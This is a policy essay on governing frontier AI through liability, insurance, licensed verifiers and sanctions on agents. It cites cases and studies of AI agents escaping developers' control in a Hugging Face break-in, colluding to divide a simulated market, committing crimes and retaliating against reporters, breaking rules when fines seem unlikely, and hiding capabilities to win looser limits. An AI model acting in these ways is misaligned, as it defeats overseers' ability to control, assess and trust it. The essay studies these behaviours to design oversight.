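Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because they had to pay when buildings burned and wanted honest tests of a new technology. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests today, and Weil argues that this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who didn't buy it, so AI developers' customers have less reason to demand strict tests.

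Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is good evidence that insurers can support honest testing when accidents are common. An insurer that misjudged electrical wiring in the 1890s would have learned of its mistake from its claims, but one that misjudges the chance of an AI catastrophe may see no claims for decades.

Nuclear power is a closer precedent because serious accidents are rare. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led American insurers to form pools to cover reactors before any had melted down. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying three features of nuclear liability for AI: it is strict, it falls on one party only, and it has a cap. The cap keeps the risk insurable, and if it is well above what a company could pay, victims are better off than with unlimited liability and no insurance.

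The insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute reported this to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

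It is hard to say how much insurance contributed to the nuclear industry's safety record, because a federal agency licensed and inspected the same reactors throughout. The nuclear precedent is therefore for insurance combined with a strong regulator. Trout agrees that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

Price-Anderson also has a second layer, under which the operators of every licensed reactor pay a retrospective charge if an accident costs more than the reactor's own insurance covers. Suppose five AI developers had a similar arrangement, each carrying $10 billion of cover, and one of them caused $60 billion of harm. Its policy would pay the first $10 billion and the five would split the other $50 billion, or $10 billion each if they shared it equally. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety.

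A recent proposal would instead divide the excess according to risk, which a formula could approximate from inputs such as each company's computing power and AI revenue (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). American banks pay for deposit insurance in a similar way. These two inputs measure a company's size better than its care, so the formula should also include inspection results. Otherwise, a developer that improved its safeguards would pay just as much.

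The charges also come due right after a major AI disaster, when investors might abandon the whole industry. Developers that looked able to pay $10 billion a week earlier might no longer be able to.

### Doubts about insurers

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has hardly any. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and reactors before they had much loss data, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage. But a price high enough to satisfy an insurer who is unsure of the risk may not reflect how careful a particular developer is. The premium encourages care only if the insurer can tell a developer with a 2% risk from one with a 3% risk.

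Losses may also be correlated. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million, expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, it has less than a 1-in-500 chance of paying more than $200 million. If all the clients use the same AI model, and a failure of that model would cause all the losses at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

No private insurer can cover the largest losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost more. He suggests a public backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, under which the government shares extreme losses up to a total of $100 billion a year. A backstop would help victims, but it could make developers less careful if they didn't pay for it.

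In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but see limits to how much they can. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises sceptics' evidence that insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, and even encouraged clients to hide information or treat safety as box-ticking. Competition explains much of this. An insurer that pays for safety research can't stop its rivals from using the results, and one that sets strict conditions may lose clients.

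Trout replies that insurers do the most good where companies are judgment-proof, overconfident and racing one another, and he finds signs of all three in frontier AI. He recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because they don't transfer the risk to anyone else. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from a mandate, although it didn't fund the research.

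Weil relies on competition to make insurers price risk accurately, while Trout wants to remove most of the competition because he thinks it makes them lenient. Trout is probably right about catastrophic risk. An insurer that charges too little for a 1-in-1,000 risk will usually profit for many years and take business from more careful rivals. But a single insurer can overcharge or grow lazy, and a mutual owned by five developers might go easy on its owners, so a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's work.

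### The market in 2026

Insurers already sell some AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. These losses are fairly small, and insurers can learn to price them from experience.

At the same time, American insurers are removing AI cover from ordinary business policies. Three standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the broadest, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use these exclusions or their own versions. By mid-year,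 a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states.

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover, because a record in a state filing doesn't show that a customer's policy has changed. An insurance lawyer told Jergler in July that insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

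The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but insurers might also refuse to cover developers. A government that requires developers to buy insurance can't easily make anyone sell it. If a mandate required $10 billion of cover and no insurer offered that much, the law would in effect ban frontier development. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should make that decision openly. A sensible mandate would start with an amount that insurers will sell and raise it on a published schedule, with a mutual insurer ready to provide any required cover that other insurers won't.

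### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

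California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The case is an important test of enforcement after the event, but it doesn't test the deterrence formula, because the state isn't asking for damages equal to the harm.

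The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each time as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to a little over $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court found that the company had misled a million users and counted each one, the penalties would be $5 billion. A developer can't sensibly decide how much to spend on precautions when the possible penalty varies this much.

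Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Ordinary compensation for that would probably be small compared with the harm the same agents might have done to a hospital or a power company. Weil designed near-miss damages for this kind of case, but a court would have great difficulty awarding them under current law.

The suit also shows how heavily liability depends on information. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. The state learned of the larger number through its investigation, but it alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A private victim with less money and no subpoena power before filing suit would find it even harder to prove what happened.

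Other cases may test liability more directly. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harms linked to ChatGPT includes negligence and strict liability claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Four advocacy groups have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money.

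Court orders may be California's most useful remedy, because they could change how OpenAI tests its next model, whatever the size of the penalties. But courts don't employ AI engineers, so a judge who orders OpenAI to isolate its test systems will need someone outside the court to check that it has done so.

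## Licensed private verifiers

Courts, insurers and governments all need outside experts to check what a developer has done. Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market that would supply these experts by requiring each developer to hire a licensed private verifier. They first described the idea in December 2019 and published a revised version in a law journal in 2026.

Dean Ball, who used to work in the White House's science and technology office, argues for a version he calls "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. According to Weil, the nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom calls the verifiers independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

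### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies can't turn a broad demand, such as that a model be safe, into precise requirements quickly enough. Most governments hope that industry standards bodies will do this. But one international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, mostly requires a company to adopt a responsible-AI policy, assess its impacts and keep records. The company still decides what counts as "fairness" and how to measure it, so two companies could meet the standard with very different models.

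Relying on standards bodies also creates a democratic deficit, because private experts make choices that citizens should control. Engineers from the companies that will use the standards fill most seats on the committees that write them, and the public has to buy the finished standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards. They don't object to private engineers writing safety rules for steam boilers, as the Franklin Institute did in 1836, because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People disagree much more about when an algorithm discriminates or how much risk is worth taking for a useful product.

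China is a partial exception to the technical deficit. A state-authorised standards body there wrote numerical tests for generative AI soon after the government issued its rules in 2023. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody knows how these tests will affect the quality and cost of AI systems. Counting refusals is also much easier than finding out whether a determined expert could get a model to help with a weapon.

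### How a regulatory market works

The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several verifiers that can show their methods achieve the outcome. Each developer must sign a contract with one of them and can switch later. The verifier writes its own requirements, and the government can authorise it to collect fines, so it has more power than an ordinary auditor.

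Verifiers compete on cost and efficiency, but they aren't supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because any verifier that fails to achieve the outcome the government requires loses its licence. Suppose two verifiers are equally good at finding dangerous models, but one takes six weeks and charges $8 million, while the other has automated its tests and takes two weeks and charges $3 million. Developers will choose the second, and the public will be just as well protected. Hadfield and Clark expect this kind of competition to attract investors, as well as engineers who wouldn't work for a government agency.

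They describe how the scheme might reduce the risk that frontier models help people make biological weapons:

1. The government announces when it expects to license verifiers, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. A group of experts judges the applicants. A verifier's work must justify high confidence that the best available attacks couldn't make a model help terrorists produce listed toxins.
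3. The licensed verifiers compete for contracts and attack developers' models to look for weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming.
4. The experts re-examine the verifiers, often at first, and make the licensing criteria more specific as they learn.
5. If a verifier's work isn't good enough, the government adds conditions to its licence, suspends it or takes it away.

The experts decide what counts as "high confidence" and which attacks are the best available. A regulatory market therefore relies on official judgment in this case almost as much as a licensing agency does, although the officials judge verifiers rather than models.

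A regulatory market is much better suited to common harms than to rare catastrophes, because the government can assess verifiers by counting common harms and rely less on judgment. If the self-driving cars under one verifier drive a billion miles a year and the target is one serious crash per million miles, officials expect about 1,000 crashes and will soon notice 2,000. A year's count of biological attacks would reveal little about a verifier, because the expected number is close to zero whether the verifier is good or bad.

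The scheme might also help developers that sell in many countries. One verifier could, for example, hold licences from Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates and check a developer's product against each country's target. The developer would deal with one verifier instead of three agencies. The countries wouldn't have to agree on a common standard, which is an advantage while the United States and China are unlikely to agree on detailed rules.

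Hadfield and Clark also expect licensed verifiers to save officials work, because a government might oversee five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies. That argument fails for frontier AI, which has only about five leading developers. A government that licensed three verifiers to watch five developers would save very little supervision and add a layer of organisations that could fail. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers would be too few to sustain a competitive market, and five isn't many more.

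Verifiers are also scarce. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of a workshop held in Paris in February 2026, acknowledges that the market for AI assurance is still small. Participants said industry demand was weak and venture capitalists hesitated to invest. A law that forced developers to buy verification would create demand, but a market with five customers might still attract little investment.

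### Four legal versions

American lawmakers' versions of the idea differ mainly in whether developers have to take part and what they get in return.

| Version | Status | The verifier's role | What the developer gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Sets the safety standards, with accreditation from the state attorney general | A shield from liability for harm |
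| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Certifies companies; the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers | Help in court, but not a complete shield |
| Ohio's bill | Introduced | Verifies developers under a state licence | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim can rebut |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the U.S. House | Assesses the largest developers on a continuing basis | Compliance with a federal duty |

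Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the model. SB 813 departed furthest from what Hadfield and Clark want, because it would have let the private organisation set the standards as well as check compliance with them. The attorney general's power to accredit that organisation would have been a weak substitute for a public decision about how much risk is acceptable.

A safe harbour is a legal protection for developers that meet a standard or hold a certificate. Supporters want it to give developers a reason to take part. Fathom lists tort protection among the possible incentives, along with insurance cover and an advantage over competitors. But a safe harbour can make developers less careful once they have qualified for it. Weil objects that the protection in SB 813 replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk by any cost-effective means with a narrow one to do whatever qualifies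 for the protection.

Suppose a developer discovers a flaw after its model has passed. The repair would cost $20 million and reduce expected harm by $60 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would make the repair, but one with a complete shield would save nothing on liability by making it. A rebuttable presumption falls in between, because victims can still win by proving carelessness. If the presumption halved their chance of winning, the repair would save the developer $30 million and still be worthwhile. If it cut their chance to a quarter of what it was, the repair would save only $15 million, and a self-interested developer would skip it.

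The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring very large developers to undergo verification, which removes the need for a reward. A legislature that can pass such a requirement shouldn't also offer immunity. States that can't pass one should offer at most a weak presumption, which ends when the developer learns of a danger the verifier missed.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

Under the July version of the bill, a verifier may see a developer's unredacted materials and records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Verifiers may hire specialists for parts of the work but remain responsible for all of it. The Government Accountability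 Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

The standard that verifiers apply is less satisfactory. They assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected damage is $5 billion. It would pass even if the developer had left out a $10 million safeguard that would halve the risk. The bill should also require every precaution that costs clearly less than the harm it prevents. The Under Secretary might be able to add this through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

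This definition also recreates the democratic deficit. A private verifier, hired by the developer, would have to decide how to weigh a model's benefits to its users against a small chance of mass death. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments should make such choices and leave the methods to the verifiers.

Under the July version of Trahan's bill, the developer hires its own verifier. Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The final bill should have government officials choose the verifier, so that the developer can no longer look for a lenient one. Very little would change if officials only approved the developer's choice.

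### Why bounties fail

A verifier also needs a reason to stay vigilant once it has a client. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that paying a verifier for each unsafe developer it catches, and nothing if it catches none, is self-defeating.

In one model, a verifier first decides whether to be careful or lax. A careful verifier pays for good staff and tools, which leaves it with a profit of r_h before any payment from the government. A lax one saves that money and makes a higher profit, r_l. The careful verifier catches an unsafe developer with probability p_h, and the lax one with probability p_l. Developers are racing one another to market, and they see whether the verifier is careful before deciding whether to be safe. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the verifier is careful.

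Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay an amount g for each developer that a verifier oversees. Under the bounty, the verifier gets g only when it catches an unsafe developer. Under what they call "Vigilant Incentives", it gets g every time, but has to give it back if it misses unsafe conduct. With their main values (r_h = −1, r_l = 0, p_h = 0.6, p_l = 0 and g = 1.2), a verifier earns the following:

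| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: careful verifier | Bounty: lax verifier | Vigilant payment: careful verifier | Vigilant payment: lax verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under the bounty, if a verifier invests in good tools, its clients behave well, so it has nobody to catch and loses 1. It does better by being lax, and the developers then go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a careful verifier still catches nobody and so never collects it.

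The vigilant payment rewards the verifier for deterring unsafe conduct as well as for catching it. When developers respond to the verifier's effort, a careful verifier earns r_h + g. A lax one earns r_l + gp_l², because it keeps the payment only if it catches the unsafe conduct anyway. (The detection rate is squared presumably because developers compete in pairs, and the verifier has to catch both.) Being careful pays if

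g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With the values above, g has to be more than 1, the extra cost of being careful. If a lax verifier had a detection rate of 0.5, g would have to exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33. A lax verifier that sometimes catches unsafe conduct has less to lose by staying lax, so the government has to offer more to make it careful.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 verifiers and 50 developers that tended to copy their more successful peers. The bounty had almost no effect. Vigilant payments led many verifiers to invest, and unsafe conduct became less common in the "dilemma zone", where racing leads developers to act unsafely even though society would be better off if they were all careful.

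Some verifiers stayed lax because, if developers become safe out of habit, a lax verifier earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Verifiers then cut back on checking, and unsafe developers can return. The government could reduce this complacency by planting faults, for example by asking a developer to hide a known weakness in a test copy of a model and withdrawing the payment from any verifier that failed to find it. Verifiers would then have to check carefully even when every developer was behaving well.

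Verifiers also stop being careful if developers will be unsafe regardless of what verifiers do. In that case, g would have to be above about 2.8 for a careful verifier to do better than a lax one. Bova and colleagues treat this partly as an advantage, because it stops verifiers from slowing developers down when the risk is low and speed is valuable. But it would be a serious flaw if the risk were high and the penalties were too weak to deter anyone.

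### Comparison with direct regulation

Bova and colleagues also replaced the verifiers with a government regulator that had the same 60% detection rate. The regulator reduced risk more than the market did, and eliminated unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone, because it never became lax. But it also caused much more over-regulation, because it kept punishing fast developers even where society would prefer them to take the risk. Bova and colleagues conclude that the market is better when the government doesn't know how dangerous a technology is.

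This comparison is unfair to direct regulation because the modelled regulator scrutinises every developer equally and can never decide that a technology is harmless. The main argument for having a regulator is that it can make such decisions. A real agency could start with strict checks and relax them as evidence came in.

The result also depends on the basic model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to the rest of society, over-regulation matters much less and they consider higher payments justified. By the same reasoning, the direct regulator's main fault also matters less. For AI models that could cause a catastrophe, where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, their results support direct regulation more than their conclusion suggests.

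### Finding what the verifier missed

The vigilant payment works only if the government finds out when a verifier has missed something. Bova and colleagues assume it can, and acknowledge that this requires officials who know the latest systems and can monitor developers independently.

The payment has to be much larger if the government finds only some of the misses. Suppose it finds a fraction d of them and a lax verifier catches nothing. The lax verifier then expects to keep g(1 − d), while a careful one earns g − 1, so g must exceed 1/d. If officials recheck a random 20% of assessments, as in the Gujarat trial, and always find any unsafe conduct in those they recheck, g must exceed 5.

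If careful work costs a verifier $5 million a year more per developer than lax work, the payment has to exceed $5 million when the government finds every miss, and $25 million when it finds one in five. In the second case, payments for five developers would total more than $125 million a year, which is more than the $100 million a year that the June draft of the federal bill would have given to CAISI. Developers could pay this through a fee, but the money might be better spent on finding more misses.

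A deposit would cost the government less. A verifier that put up $25 million for each developer, and lost it after a serious miss, would have the same reason to be careful. The government would have to cover only the cost of careful work and of tying up the money. But a small nonprofit such as METR might not be able to afford the deposit. Bova and colleagues raise a similar concern about vigilant payments, since few organisations would want a business that one missed danger could destroy.

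Some problems that a verifier misses will stay hidden for years. A model might conceal a dangerous ability, or a developer's poor security might go unnoticed because nobody attacks it. A government should therefore withhold part of the verifier's payment until the model has been in use for some time, and be able to reclaim it if later evidence shows that the verifier should have found the problem.

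### Shopping for leniency

Weil's main objection to licensed verifiers is that developers will choose the most lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies. A verifier may win business by automating its tests and charging less for equally good work. But a verifier can also be quick and cheap because its checks aren't thorough, and a developer may prefer it for that reason.

Hadfield and Freedman defend the model in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* by pointing out that the verifiers, not the developers, design and run the tests. Andrew Freedman is Fathom's chief executive, so he is defending his own organisation's plan, though Fathom accepts no money from corporations. Their argument is correct, and it means a developer couldn't weaken a particular verifier's test, but the developer could still hire whichever verifier had the weakest one.

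Their stronger answer is that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, it has lost its independence or its methods are out of date. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for including this power and for holding developers and verifiers to a single public standard. Revocation works much like a vigilant payment, because a lax verifier risks losing its future profits. If a licence is worth $30 million in future profits and being lax saves $5 million a year, the verifier will stay careful only if it thinks being lax carries more than about a one-in-six chance each year of losing the licence.

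The threat of removing a verifier would be hard to carry out in a small market. With three verifiers and five developers, removing one verifier could leave two developers without anyone to check them, and the other verifiers might not have the staff to take over. Officials who knew this would hesitate to act. They would need milder penalties, such as barring a verifier from taking new clients. They would also need a public team that could fill in for a removed verifier for a few months.

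Weil also thinks that the defence undermines itself. A government that could judge verifiers' technical work and resist pressure from powerful companies would have much less need for private verifiers. This is a good argument, but it doesn't account for the fact that finding one mistake can be much easier than doing the whole assessment. If a verifier certifies that a model won't help with biological weapons and a small government team gets such help from it within a week, the team has shown that the certificate was wrong without designing a full assessment. Government institutes such as CAISI already have staff who do this kind of testing. It wouldn't reveal every failure, though, because attacking a model reveals little about whether managers ignored a warning.

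Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what happens when governments neglect this work. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the law protected them from liability for their mistakes. Aviation officials relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark conclude that a regulatory market can't make up for a lack of money or political will.

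Proponents also hope that verifiers will expose rivals that cheat to win clients. That may work for self-driving cars, where anyone can study crashes. It is less likely to work at a frontier developer, because a rival verifier can't see the internal records, and a verifier known for public accusations might struggle to attract clients.

Hadfield and Freedman cite successful precedents for private regulation under public control. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But brokerage firms generally have to belong to FINRA and can't switch to a more lenient private regulator. FINRA is therefore a precedent for delegating oversight to a private body, but not for letting regulated companies choose among several.

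The most direct solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the verifier. Weil wants insurers to do this, and suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to link verification to insurance. Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers can't price AI risk until the government sets clear liability rules. The government could start assigning verifiers sooner, and the Gujarat trial suggests that this would work if officials also controlled the payment and rechecked the results.

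Government assignment would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to encourage better methods. Officials could replace some of that competition by giving more work to the verifiers whose findings held up best when a second team checked them. The officials would have to measure accuracy rather than the number of problems found. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system which favours verifiers for catching unsafe developers is in effect a bounty, and that bounties also encourage verifiers to exaggerate or invent violations.

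## Rules and sanctions applied to AI agents themselves

Verifiers, insurers and courts put pressure on the company that makes an AI system. Some researchers want to govern agents directly, through the rules of the market, workplace or test environment where they act, because testing agents one at a time may reveal little about what a thousand will do together. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents shared discoveries and divided the work.

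### A public graph of penalties

Pierucci and colleagues proposed the most detailed version, "Institutional AI", in January 2026. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn goals its developer didn't intend, and agents that are harmless alone may collude when they interact. They would treat each agent as a black box and change the payoffs of its actions.

The rules are a public graph of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent starts as Active, and successive violations move it to Warning, Fined and then Suspended. The graph also has routes back, such as a warning expiring or a fined agent earning credits through good conduct. One program, the Oracle, searches public records such as prices and action logs for signs of a violation. Another, the Controller, imposes the penalty the graph prescribes and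 records it in a permanent log.

If the agents' combined actions are a, and agent i would normally receive u_i(a), its payoff under the rules is

u_i(a) − S_i(a),

where S_i(a) is the sanction. If the Oracle catches every violation, a sanction larger than the most an agent could gain is enough to make violations unprofitable. If it catches a violation only with probability p, the condition becomes pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the gain from colluding.

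Suppose an agent gains 10 by colluding and faces a 40% chance of detection, which brings a sanction worth 30. The expected sanction is 12, so colluding leaves the agent 2 worse off on average. If the chance of detection falls to 30%, the expected sanction is 9 and colluding leaves the agent 1 better off. The break-even chance is one in three, so a modest error in estimating the chance of detection can reverse the result.

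Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach scales well because an overseer could verify the graph once and then track each agent's standing, whereas checking every pair among 1,200 agents would take 719,400 checks. This is too optimistic, because the graph works only if sanctions exceed the gains from breaking the rules. A larger or more capable group may find bigger gains, so someone would have to keep recalculating whether the sanctions are large enough.

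### An experiment on collusion

The same group tested the idea in a simulated Cournot market, in which companies choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two language models each ran a company that could make two products. Collusion meant dividing the market, with each company specialising in one product.

Pierucci and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first condition, the models had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, the graph applied, with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit and a minimum fine of $200.

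| | No rules | Written prohibition | Graph with sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average collusion score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and by 1.21 compared with the prohibition, both large effects. Collusion fell in all six pairs. The prohibition alone had almost no effect on average, and the GPT-5 Mini pair colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

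The fines may not have caused the whole improvement. Under the graph, each model also received a notice every round with its current standing and advice to diversify across products, while models under the prohibition received no such feedback. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would have separated the two effects.

The Oracle also looked for concentration and specialisation, which the collusion score is based on, so the models may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Total profits fell by about 16%, but fines came out of profits, so this figure doesn't measure how much buyers gained. The threat of sanctions was often not enough, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

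### Whether sanctions mean anything to a model

A language model has no money of its own and may not remember earlier punishments. The fines in the Cournot market could still influence the models because their prompts told them to maximise long-run profit, which the fines reduced. Sanctions can't make compliance the best choice for an agent whose goals they don't affect, although Pierucci and colleagues say that the right sanctions do this whatever the agent's internal goals.

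*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town whose inhabitants, all Grok models, could work, vote, steal and set fire to buildings. In one study, a single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Some offenders also retaliated against the agents who had reported them.

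Prevention worked much better. When software checked each action before it took effect, it blocked 341 attempted crimes over 18 runs, and no crimes occurred. Two of the three researchers designed the underlying protocol, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so this was an easy test. The comparison is still useful because blocking an action doesn't depend on what the agent cares about.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting language-model agents punish one another didn't make them more cooperative at any model size tested, although punishment often makes people more cooperative.

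AI agents can comply less with a rule when told of a small fine than when told of no fine. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state rule required the company to use environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. With the rule alone, ten of the models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 100% to 34%.

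Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so it was profitable on average when the fine was also $2,400 but unlikely to be imposed. The seven models' behavior shifted in the direction predicted by the formula pS ≥ Δπ, under which a fine deters if its probability times its size is at least the gain from breaking the rule. This suggests that some models respond to sanctions. But most of them had always obeyed the rule before any fine was mentioned, so rule-makers should avoid attaching a small penalty to conduct that agents already treat as forbidden.

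It is harder to explain why a bare rule worked so well here and so badly in the Cournot market. One likely reason is that a supplier either has a certificate or doesn't, whereas market division emerges gradually over many rounds in which the model's feedback shows rising profits.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions such as lower scores or rewards, limits on what an agent can do, and exclusion from the network. Some sanctions work regardless of what the agent wants. For example, an agent that has lost its trading permission can't collude in that market. Reputation can work in a similar way if buyers avoid sellers with bad records. In a simulated marketplace, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) found that reputation penalties limited a language-model merchant instructed to exploit the system's tolerance for small lies.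 The penalties worked best when every excess complaint counted, rather than only those that pushed the total over a threshold. For serious harms, overseers should rely on blocking and exclusion, and use fines mainly for conduct that is too ambiguous to block.

### Capabilities that an agent can hide but not fake

The right permissions and penalties for an AI agent depend on what it can do, which the agent may know better than its overseer. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent can hide an ability by deliberately failing at a hard problem, but can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

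This reduces the number of lies a rule has to deter. If agents have three possible levels of capability, there are six possible false claims about an agent's level, but only three understate it. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle for this setting, in which an agent must report honestly and then act as recommended. The rule has to make both worthwhile together, because an agent might understate its abilities and then misuse the permissions it receives.

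In the main example, the overseer sets a cap on an agent's actions, such as a spending limit. The right action lies between 0 and 1 and depends on circumstances that only the agent sees. The agent prefers an action that is too high by b, its bias, and can't go above c, its capability. If the overseer knew b and c, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b.

| | Weaker agent (c = 0.8) | Stronger agent (c = 1) | What the stronger agent does |
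| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias falls with capability | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Bias 0.1, best cap 0.9 | Shows its full ability, to get the looser cap |
| Bias rises with capability | Bias 0.1, best cap 0.8 | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Passes for the weaker agent, to get the looser cap |

A schedule of caps gives agents reason to show their true capability only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises. If more capable agents are less biased, the overseer does as well with tests as it would with full knowledge. If they are more biased, tests don't help, and the overseer's best option is a single cap for all agents.

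The second result is a problem for developers' safety policies, which generally impose stricter conditions on models that score higher on tests of dangerous abilities. If the most capable models are also the least aligned, such a policy gives them a reason to score low. The policy can still work if the model doesn't connect its score with the stricter conditions, or if testers can bring out its abilities without its cooperation.

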